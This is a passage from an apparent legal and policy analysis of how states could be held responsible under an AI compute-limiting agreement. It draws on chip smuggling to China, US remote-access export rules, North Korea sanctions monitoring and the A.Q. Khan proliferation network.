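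China is the destination in all four cases and gains computing power when the chips arrive. It has not promised anyone that it will refuse them. GZERO Media reports that vendors inside China may legally sell chips that the United States restricts, and that public records show Chinese research institutes and universities were buying them as late as November 2026.

Under an AI agreement that limited chips, those records would become important evidence. If a public university or state institute is a state organ, its purchase is China's own act under Article 4 of the ILC Articles, and an accuser need not prove that Beijing ordered it. Likewise, if a ministry bought the servers in the alleged Lui scheme, the purchase would be China's act, but the smuggling would not be unless Chinese officials had instructed or controlled the smugglers. Prosecutors can convict Lui without identifying the buyer,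 because the export needed a licence whoever the buyer was, so his trial may reveal little about which government body paid.

A state may also learn of plans to use restricted chips through its local governments. Engadget cites Bloomberg's finding that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. Bloomberg's 2025 analysis drew partly on investment approvals by local authorities, whose official acts count as acts of the state. An approval that names the chips would show that an official knew of the plan, but not that anyone in government helped to obtain them.

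US officials now believe that more than 115,000 smuggled chips have reached China. Engadget summarised this as "China has already smuggled" them, which doesn't distinguish the government from private smugglers and their customers. The evidence on the government's role is also mixed. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers were tightening checks on imports of Nvidia chips, partly to push companies towards domestic suppliers.

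The Megaspeed case raises the question of a state link most directly, because some American officials suspect that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. The New York Times reports that US intelligence officials have determined that she gave information to Chinese intelligence officers. CNN, however, reported that officials disagreed about whether China had recruited her, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. The Chinese foreign ministry called the claims "entirely groundless", according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*.

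Even if the suspicion is correct, Megaspeed's shipments would not be an act of China, because the alleged task was to influence Nvidia's chief executive, not to move servers. Someone who passes information to an intelligence service can also run a business for profit. Under Article 8, an accuser would need evidence that Chinese officials instructed, directed or controlled the diversion itself, such as an order for chips, payment from an agency, or delivery to a state body. If investigators found that the service had set up Megaspeed as a cover, China could no longer rely on the company's separate identity.

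The blacklisting does not supply that evidence either. One of the six other firms on the list, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. That connects Megaspeed's group with Alibaba, but not with the Chinese government. The Commerce Department made no finding about state control and did not need one, because the Entity List concerns the firms' conduct.

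### North Korea and the record of its suppliers

UN sanctions on North Korea impose the kind of duty that the chip cases lack. Resolution 1718, which the Security Council adopted after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, requires every UN member to prevent the supply of listed goods to the country. The duty covers goods that pass through a member's territory, that its nationals supply, or that travel on ships flying its flag. The governments of the dealer, the port and the ship may therefore all have a duty to stop the same shipment, and none can excuse its own failure by blaming the others. If the chip rules had worked this way, Singapore could not have said that enforcing them was a matter for Washington.

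In 2009 the Council created a panel of up to seven experts to investigate violations, and in 2013 it added an eighth. The experts could not compel anyone to answer, but they wrote to governments, examined seized cargo and published reports that named ships, firms and the countries where they operated. The reports usually included the governments' replies, so readers could see which governments had explained themselves.

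The panel's investigation of the *Chong Chon Gang* shows how evidence can differ along one route. In July 2013 Panama stopped this North Korean freighter on its way from Cuba and found fighter aircraft, missile parts and other arms on board. Cuba said the weapons were its own obsolete arms, which North Korea was to repair and return. The panel concluded that the shipment still broke the sanctions. Cuba's government had admitted sending the cargo, so nobody had to infer its role. In July 2014 the Security Council's sanctions committee blacklisted the ship's operator but no Cuban body.

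In 2017 the panel reported that Glocom, a company that advertised military radios from Malaysia, was a front for North Korea's main intelligence agency. Malaysian police then said the authorities were dissolving two companies connected with it. If the panel was right, Glocom's business was North Korea's own act. Malaysia's responsibility as the host state depended on what it should have noticed. The report put Malaysia on notice, which is perhaps the most useful thing a monitoring body can do to support a state's duty to prevent violations.

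However, the Council had to vote each year to renew the panel, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. By then the United States and others had accused Russia of buying North Korean shells and missiles, which the sanctions forbid. The sanctions still bound every state, but nobody had a UN mandate to report on whether states were complying.

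Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, announced a replacement for the UN panel in October 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In its first report, in May 2025, the team accused Russia of trading arms with North Korea and of supplying it with more refined oil than the UN limit allows. The team does not need Russia's consent and can draw on its members' intelligence. But all its members are American allies or partners, and Russia and China dispute its legitimacy. A government that the team accuses can dismiss the report as the work of a rival. That was harder when the panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert.

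A verification body for AI would face the same danger if one powerful member could end its mandate. The drafters could make the mandate continue until members vote to end it, so that a veto would keep the inspectors in place.

### Restricting exports without a verdict

Since June 2023, European Union sanctions law has allowed the Council, where member governments decide, to ban exports of particular sensitive goods to a country outside the EU. The Council may do this only if the country has systematically and persistently failed to prevent the goods from being sent on to Russia, despite earlier EU contacts and offers of help. The EU is supposed to try talks and sanctions on individual firms first.

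The test resembles the due diligence standard, but meeting it does not establish a breach of international law. A country outside the EU has no duty to enforce EU sanctions, so it breaks no promise by letting goods through. The EU is only restricting what its own companies sell, so it does not need to show a breach or decide whether the other government is complicit, careless or short of customs officers.

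The EU did not use the tool for more than two years. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, made the first proposal to use it, which would restrict exports of radios and computer-controlled machine tools to Kyrgyzstan. These goods have civilian uses, but Russia's arms industry and army also want them. Kyrgyzstan's government denies helping Russia evade sanctions, but the EU can restrict the exports without disproving this.

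A rule of this kind for AI chips would suit the Thai evidence well. An exporting state could limit sales to a country that imported far more chips than its working data centres could use, and lift the limit when the country accounted for the difference. This would give that country's government a reason to investigate without anyone having to accuse it of smuggling.

A ban on sales to a whole country hits its honest buyers too, and harms an overstretched government as much as a complicit one. The choice of target can also depend more on a country's power than on the evidence. Far more restricted goods reach Russia through mainland China and Hong Kong than through Kyrgyzstan, but the EU has sanctioned individual firms in China and Hong Kong and has not proposed a country-wide ban on either. Smugglers can also move to the next country. The US rule of November 2026 partly guards against this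 by adding licence requirements for chips bound for five countries at once, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, without accusing any of their governments.

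## Foreign subsidiaries and researchers abroad: which state must act

The American licensing rule of November 2026 also covers chips that stay in Malaysia or Thailand but work for customers in China. Such customers don't need to smuggle chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre, have its engineers log in from Shenzhen, and download the finished model. If an AI agreement prohibited the training run, Malaysia and China could each argue that the other should have stopped it, because the company was Chinese and the machines were in Malaysia.

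### Power to regulate and the duty to use it

A state may regulate anyone's conduct on its territory, and its own nationals' conduct anywhere. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 relies on both powers, applying to anyone who makes a chemical weapon in the UK and to British nationals and companies incorporated in Britain who make one abroad. Some governments claim wider powers. The United States, for example, regulates certain foreign companies because Americans own or control them, and certain foreign goods because their makers used American technology. Other governments have often disputed these claims.

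A state has more power to make laws about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. C could make it a crime for its citizens to train a forbidden model in B, but its police could not enter the warehouse to arrest them. C would have to wait for the engineers to come home or ask B to hand them over.

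Having the power to regulate does not oblige a state to use it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) say that, on human rights, governments are generally neither required to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbidden to. C would therefore break no promise by ignoring its engineers in B unless the AI agreement required it to do something about them. A practical argument for this rule is that if every power brought responsibility, governments would claim as few powers as possible and lose ways of stopping their own companies.

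Once a state has a duty to prevent something, its powers affect how much it must do. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia had to do more than other states because it had more influence over the killers. A home state cannot send inspectors to the country where a subsidiary operates, but the parent company's directors, bank accounts and head office are within reach of the home state's ordinary police and courts. It could order the directors to stop the training run or freeze the money that pays for it. A home state that claims it had no means of stopping a foreign subsidiary is therefore usually wrong, at least if the parent company still controls the subsidiary.

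### Where a company belongs

The leading case on the nationality of companies is *Barcelona Traction*. The company supplied electricity in Catalonia but was incorporated in Toronto in 1911. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium sued Spain because Belgians owned most of the shares. In 1970 the ICJ rejected the claim because only Canada could bring it. The right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose laws it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The Court feared that claims by every shareholder's government would create confusion and insecurity in international business.

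The judgment concerned which state may sue on a company's behalf, not which state must control the company, but a government could still cite it to try to avoid responsibility. Suppose the company from A had set up a subsidiary in B to lease the warehouse. Under the *Barcelona Traction* rule, the subsidiary would be a national of B, and A could argue that it had promised to supervise only its own companies.

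The ICJ accepted that the law sometimes disregards a company's legal form, and the International Law Commission wrote an exception into its 2006 articles on diplomatic protection, the law on how states take up their nationals' claims. Under the exception, a company has the nationality of another state if that state's nationals control it, its management and financial control are both there, and it has no substantial business where it is incorporated. This would cover a shell company registered on a Caribbean island and run from A. It would not cover the subsidiary in B, because its illegal data centre is a substantial business there.

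The law of the sea treaty offers a better model for an AI agreement. If one state is home to a seabed mining company and another state or its nationals effectively control it, both states must sponsor it. An AI agreement could require both A and B to supervise the subsidiary, so that neither could use the place where it is registered as a reason to do nothing.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

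*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. BIS therefore treats a Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Malaysia as Chinese, even though it is Malaysian under the *Barcelona Traction* rule.

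An amount counts as significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The company's 2,000 chips in B would be well above it.

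The threshold is much looser than the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 16. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would reach the draft's cap on training runs in about five and a half weeks, so a Chinese customer could stay within the American threshold and still break the cap. BIS also aims to keep computing power from particular countries, while the draft would restrict everyone.

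Splitting the work among several sites does not necessarily avoid the American rule, because BIS adds together linked data centres that share resources and workloads. The rule also continues to apply after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre in Malaysia begins serving a large Chinese customer a year after it opens, it needs a licence even if it took no part in the export. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online.

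To meet these requirements, suppliers must learn who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects them to keep records of the centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under an AI agreement, the same records could show what a supplier and its government had reason to know.

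The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. BIS also warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

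The most disputed part of the rule is BIS's position that its October 2023 controls already prohibited sending chips to a third country so that a Chinese company could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. If an AI agreement had required the United States to prohibit such rentals in 2025, other members could have cited that advice as evidence that it had not.

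### Chinese developers that train abroad

Chinese companies have been open about using foreign data centres. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when they began leasing or building capacity abroad. He expected it to affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. MeriTalk reports that Senator Cantwell cited press accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips overseas. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, warned that losing foreign capacity could lengthen the gap between its major models from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*.

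The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of these centres are in Southeast Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções* (2026), a Brazilian article. The institute warned that the share is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies disclose little. The figures are therefore better evidence that the practice is common than of its exact scale.

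If an AI agreement had capped these companies' training runs, China could hardly have claimed not to know about their foreign computing. Lau discussed it on an earnings call, and Chinese regulators could have asked his company for details. They might have known that a company rented chips abroad without knowing that it planned a forbidden run, but the rentals would have been a good reason to ask. China has not adopted the companies' conduct as its own by calling the American rule "economic coercion", because a government can defend its companies' access to chips without taking responsibility for what they train.

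The data centres and their electricity meters are in Malaysia. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would help Malaysia find an undeclared cluster but would not reveal who was renting a declared one. China is better placed to ask its companies what they are renting. A sensible agreement would require Malaysia to make cloud providers identify their large customers, and China to make its companies report their foreign runs. The verification body could then compare the two sets of records.

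### Chinese-owned companies in California

A Chinese company can also own a subsidiary inside the United States. RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners" and is owned by the Chinese firm Yuxing InfoTech, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs* reports that RiCloud agreed in 2026 to lease 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, for $120 million, to a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. The deal is odd enough to justify a question, but the US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

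Aivres, another California company, used to share the name Inspur with its Chinese parent. The United States blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in 2023, but not Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, according to a New York Times count cited by CBS News. About $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, shipped to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed.

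A sale inside the United States is not an export, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company (Carnegie Endowment, May 2026), so BIS does not consider the buyer's parent company. This appears to remain true under the November rule, which governs exports and later transfers abroad. A Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Malaysia may therefore need a licence for chips that its sister company in California can buy without one.

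This makes some sense, because the United States can search a building in San Jose but not one in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment also suggests that leaving cloud access open lets Washington see what Chinese technology companies are doing. But under an AI agreement, the United States would be the territorial state for RiCloud's chips and could not excuse a forbidden run by saying the tenant's owner was in Shenzhen.

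### The suspended affiliates rule

American law also restricts some companies because of who owns them. A firm on the Entity List can avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. The test counts indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed firms (BIS, 2025). A company owned 30 per cent by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another would face the same restrictions as its owners.

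BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects it to the trade truce in which China suspended its limits on rare earth exports.

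If the rule had been in force, it would probably not have stopped Aivres from buying chips in California, because those purchases are not exports. It would have made it harder for listed firms to buy through new subsidiaries in Asia. A 50 per cent test is easy to apply but also fairly easy to avoid, since an owner can sell down to 49 per cent and keep control by contract. The suspension also suggests that if an AI agreement let each member decide when a subsidiary counts, a member could change its rule as part of a trade deal, so the agreement itself should set the test.

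### Laws that follow people

Individuals are harder to supervise than companies because they can leave with what they know. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to apply their criminal bans on chemical weapons to their nationals abroad, and some countries have similar laws that cover much more than weapons. Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher who lived in Singapore, asked the State Department for permission to attend a blockchain conference in North Korea in 2019, and went even though it refused. Federal agents arrested him when he visited Los Angeles. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate sanctions, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison.

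If a treaty had required the United States to take reasonable measures against such help, Griffith's case would be a good defence. The government had a law in place, told him the trip was forbidden and prosecuted him afterwards. But it did not stop the talk, and an AI treaty would need to prevent banned training runs as well as punish them.

The United States has also used nationality to restrict skilled work. Controls that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 require "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain plants in China, even if they use no American equipment. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. The Dutch equipment maker ASML immediately told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants.

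When an American laboratory shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. That country is the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and became Canadian counts as Canadian. The rules exempt people with US permanent residency, published information and fundamental research. They also cover only listed technology, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for the weights (learned numbers) of advanced AI models.

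China reportedly relies more on travel restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported the next month that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports. Neither report shows that a published law required these restrictions.

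### Does the power to restrain a researcher raise the standard?

An AI agreement might require each member to take reasonable measures to stop its nationals from working on forbidden models abroad. The reasoning in *Bosnian Genocide* suggests that other states may expect more of a government that can hold a researcher's passport, because it has more influence than one that cannot. If China kept AI engineers at home to protect trade secrets, it would struggle to explain why it let them leave for a project it knew was forbidden.

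The argument is limited because the ICJ required Serbia to use only lawful means. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this freedom by law when necessary for purposes such as national security. A ban on one person's travel to a known illegal project could meet that test, but a ban on travel by every machine learning graduate would almost certainly fail it. A tribunal should not fault a government for declining to impose the broader ban. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

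A home state's duty should depend at least as much on what it knows as on its power over its citizens abroad. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld the government's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff from abroad, so the United States can put pressure on a citizen overseas. But the government knew about Agee's public campaign, and it would not normally know what an American engineer in B did at work. A home state that has received a name and an address should have to act on them. Without such notice, it should only have to pass the necessary law, tell researchers what the law forbids and offer them a safe way to report an illegal project.

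### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Governments have also tried to reduce researchers' reasons for leaving. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists were earning almost nothing. In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay such people enough to stay, and a sister centre opened in Ukraine.

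By its own count, the Moscow centre had spent more than $800 million by about 2010 on projects that employed some 70,000 scientists and technicians, or a little over $11,000 a person over more than 15 years. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed about 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. Scientists may not act as they say they would in a survey, and those who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with, but the survey is still better evidence of whether the money made a difference than a count of salaries paid.

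A similar US Energy Department programme was less well targeted. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in the projects it reviewed had not claimed any weapons experience. Some institutes were using the money to recruit younger scientists. A programme for AI researchers could have the same problem, because almost anyone in the field could claim relevant skills.

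The programme would also cost much more per person. Paying each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies $500,000 a year, a modest figure for the most sought-after researchers, would cost $2.5 billion annually, about three times what the Moscow centre spent in its first 15 years or so. Governments could afford this, but a rich backer could outbid them for the few dozen people it most needed. The programme would be most useful for the many others who would otherwise lose their work when the limits took effect.

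Russia announced its withdrawal from the centre in 2010, and the headquarters later moved to Kazakhstan. Under a duty to prevent, a state's membership of such a programme would be good evidence of effort while it lasted, but it would not excuse a government that learned of a particular recruitment and did nothing.

### Remote workers, dual nationals and emigrants

Scher and colleagues give the example of an employee who operates foreign chips from home. If state C's engineers work this way, C is the territorial state for their work as well as the state of their nationality, and its police can search their homes and seize their computers. But remote work on a training run looks much like any other programming job, so C would probably learn of it only from somebody else. The best source would be the login records in B, and the agreement should require B to share them promptly.

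The simplest rule for dual nationals is that each state of nationality must apply its criminal law to them, but the rule need not require both states to watch them equally closely. An engineer with passports from A and C who has lived in A since childhood may be unknown to C's government. The agreement could give the main duty to the country where a person normally lives, and require the other country to answer requests for information and to prosecute if the person arrives there.

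People who have left their home state and given up its citizenship are even harder for it to control. Daniel Duggan, a former American military pilot, moved to Australia, became a citizen there and gave up his American citizenship. Australian police arrested him in 2022 at the request of the United States, which alleges that he illegally trained Chinese military pilots about a decade earlier, while he was still an American. He denies the charges and has fought extradition. His case shows that a former citizen can remain answerable for what he did before he changed nationality, but that the home state may depend heavily on another country's courts.

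A person can also change nationality before doing the work. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule appeared, and the company's filings listed him as Chinese in 2025. Whatever his reasons for the change, American rules for citizens abroad no longer apply to him. A state should not be responsible for the later work of former nationals who live elsewhere. An exception would be reasonable if the government had arranged the change of nationality to disguise its own project.

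The state where someone learned the skill may also have responsibilities, as the Netherlands found after A.Q. Khan worked there. But a duty to control everyone who has studied in a country would have no practical limit. It makes more sense to require that state to protect specific secrets, such as model weights and unpublished training methods, while the person works there.

### Publishing a forbidden method

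A researcher can also help a foreign project by publishing. If an engineer in C posts a method that halves the computation a model needs, the company in B can use it without contacting her. C's responsibility would depend on whether the agreement restricted the research or its publication, because she took no part in the training run. Nobody could withdraw the method once it was public, so a duty to prevent would have to apply before publication.

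In 2012 the Netherlands required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing experiments that had made a bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. The government granted the licence and the paper appeared in *Science*. His university hospital challenged the requirement and lost in 2013. It won its appeal in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the Dutch courts never finally settled whether a state may treat a scientific paper as an export.

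Researchers object that licensing of this kind gives officials control over what scientists may publish. The objection is strong in AI, where a method that lowers the cost of a medical model may also make a forbidden model possible. An agreement could limit review to a short list of methods and let researchers publish if the government missed its deadline for a decision. It should also exempt a state from responsibility for research it reviewed in good faith if the danger became clear only later.

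### When two states give opposite orders

A company can face conflicting laws when its home state and the territorial state both regulate it. In 1982 the United States barred American companies' foreign subsidiaries from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. Sensor, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, stopped a delivery to a French customer. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver, holding that the company was Dutch because it was incorporated and had its seat in the Netherlands. The United States lifted the ban that November. Since 1996 the European Union has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and in 2021 China adopted rules that allow its commerce ministry to issue similar prohibitions.

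The November 2026 rule could create the same kind of conflict. A Malaysian data centre may have to cancel a Chinese customer's contract to satisfy Washington, and then face a claim for breach of contract or pressure from Beijing. China and Malaysia never agreed to the US limit. If all three states had joined an AI agreement, the conflict would be smaller because they would have accepted the same cap. They could still disagree about procedure, such as whose inspectors may see the customer's code. The agreement could settle this by giving the territorial state the first right to act and a short deadline, after which the home state would have to use its powers over the parent.

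Rules that depend on nationality also encourage suspicion of people who have done nothing wrong. The US Justice Department's China Initiative (2018 to 2022) was meant to combat economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants, of whom 130 were of Chinese heritage, and several cases against academics collapsed. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country.

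Treating researchers as suspects because of their nationality is unjust. It also undermines the controls, because a government that drives researchers away loses its influence over them. An AI agreement should therefore define offences by conduct, such as knowingly working on an undeclared cluster, and require each state to apply them to everyone in its territory and to its citizens abroad. Nationality would then determine which state had to act, without making anyone a suspect.

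## The A.Q. Khan network and Pakistan's denial

Abdul Qadeer Khan learned about uranium enrichment in the Netherlands, ran a state laboratory in Pakistan, and sold nuclear technology to other governments through private dealers. His career included most of the situations in which it is hard to tell a state's act from a private one. In 2004 Pakistan's government said he had acted without its authority, and the United States did not publicly dispute this. Foreign investigators never questioned Khan in person, and no court tried him for the sales.

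### How a state buying operation began to sell

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that helps concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. From 1972 Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served a centrifuge plant at Almelo. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) cites a 1979 Washington Post report that he had left four years earlier with lists of subcontractors and probably the plant's blueprints. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

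Back in Pakistan, Khan directed the enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in what became Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). Pakistan could not buy centrifuges openly, so the laboratory bought parts from European firms and hid the prohibited ones in larger "junk" orders, according to reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs, summarised in Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*.

Khan's sales grew out of his purchasing for Pakistan. Tertrais's *Kahn's Nuclear Exports* describes how Khan reportedly began in the mid-1980s to order more parts than Pakistan needed. He then sold abroad with the help of many of the same dealers. About 50 people took part, including roughly a dozen close associates.

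Iran was the first major customer. In 1987 the network offered it centrifuge drawings and parts for as many as 2,000 machines, and in 1994 and 1995 it delivered about 500 used centrifuges in pieces. North Korea received centrifuges in the late 1990s. Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan from 1999, later said it had received nearly two dozen.

Libya placed the network's largest order. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reconstructed the order after Libya gave up its weapons programme. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 and parts for 200 more. It then ordered 10,000 of a newer type. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

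Pakistan's surplus was too small to fill an order for 10,000 machines, so the dealers arranged for firms elsewhere to make the parts. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ran the trade from Dubai. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, bought components in Europe with his sons Urs and Marco. Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, oversaw the work in South Africa, and two Turkish businessmen supplied electrical equipment and castings. The IAEA found that equipment had come from entities in 13 countries.

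### The cargo of the BBC China

On 4 October 2003 the authorities examined a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers bound for Libya. The wooden boxes inside held more than 25,000 aluminium centrifuge parts and carried the logo of SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company.

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described in unusual detail how SCOPE came to make them. Tahir offered the company what looked like an order for the oil and gas industry, worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million), and sent Urs Tinner to the factory as a consultant. Tinner took back his drawings after each part was finished, saying this protected trade secrets. He erased the technical files, and when he left in October 2003 he reportedly took the hard disk from his computer. SCOPE had shipped the parts to a trading company in Dubai, and the police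 found no document connecting SCOPE with Libya.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. That conclusion needs independent support, because the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). Some comes from David Albright, a physicist who studied the network for years and who thought most of the companies involved had supplied parts unwittingly, according to a Carnegie Endowment summary of his remarks. Malaysia's own nuclear specialists also found it difficult to confirm from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

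The Malaysian government detained Tahir without trial in 2004. When it released him four years later, it did not say whether its investigation had found him innocent.

### A confession and a pardon

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its weapons programme, and then identified its suppliers to inspectors. By then Pakistani intelligence officers were arresting managers from Khan Research Laboratories. On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on television, took full responsibility and said the government had never authorised the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest.

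The confession is poor evidence of what the government knew. Khan made it after weeks of interrogation, and the people whose role was in question could decide whether to prosecute him. Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) describes a very different account in a letter he had written to his wife in December. According to the letter, a top general had asked him to send drawings and components to Iran, and another had accepted $3 million from North Korea before directing him to supply that country. But Khan expected arrest when he wrote the letter and wanted his wife to pass his version to journalists. Neither account deserves much weight unless other evidence supports it.

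### What officials knew, customer by customer

That other evidence varies with the customer, and for Iran much of it concerns discussions among Pakistan's leaders. Tertrais reports that General Zia-ul-Haq, then president, seems to have approved limited nuclear cooperation in the mid-1980s, and that the two countries' atomic energy agencies signed a secret agreement in 1987 that included training for Iranian scientists. After Zia's death in 1988, the army chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, favoured closer ties with Iran. Khan claimed that Beg explicitly authorised the transfers. Beg denied it but confirmed that the two governments had discussed nuclear matters.

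Benazir Bhutto said Iran's Hashemi Rafsanjani told her in 1989, when she was prime minister, that Pakistan's military had offered Iran nuclear technology. She said she did not approve it. The 1994 and 1995 deliveries came during her second term. Several of Pakistan's leaders therefore knew that Iran wanted the technology and that some officers wanted to provide it. This is good evidence that they should have watched Khan closely, but it does not show that the government decided to send the centrifuges.

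The evidence on North Korea is stronger, but much of it depends on a letter that Khan released. The letter is dated 15 July 1998 and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a senior North Korean official in the arms trade. According to Fox News, the writer told Khan that one Pakistani military official had already received $3 million and another had received half a million dollars and some jewellery. He also asked for documents and components to be sent back on the plane delivering missile parts.

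*North Korea paid Pakistani officials for nuclear weapons technology*, in Maclean's, reports that Khan gave the letter to the British writer Simon Henderson, who told reporters that Khan thought it disproved the claim that he was a rogue operator. The two generals named in the story denied taking money, and Pakistan's Foreign Ministry called the story "totally baseless and preposterous". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the ministry's denial alongside a report that Western intelligence officials believed the letter was authentic.

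An unnamed specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) also thought the letter genuine, partly because some details damage Khan's own story. The letter's writer treats Khan as the person in charge of the trade and accuses Pakistan's military intelligence service of interfering with it, even of trying to kill North Korea's liaison officer. This does not suggest that the military had jointly decided on the sales. The specialist also argued that the payments were bribes, since a government would be unlikely to collect its revenue in jewels from two officers. But the letter mentions an air force Boeing, which Khan could not easily have used without help from inside the armed forces.

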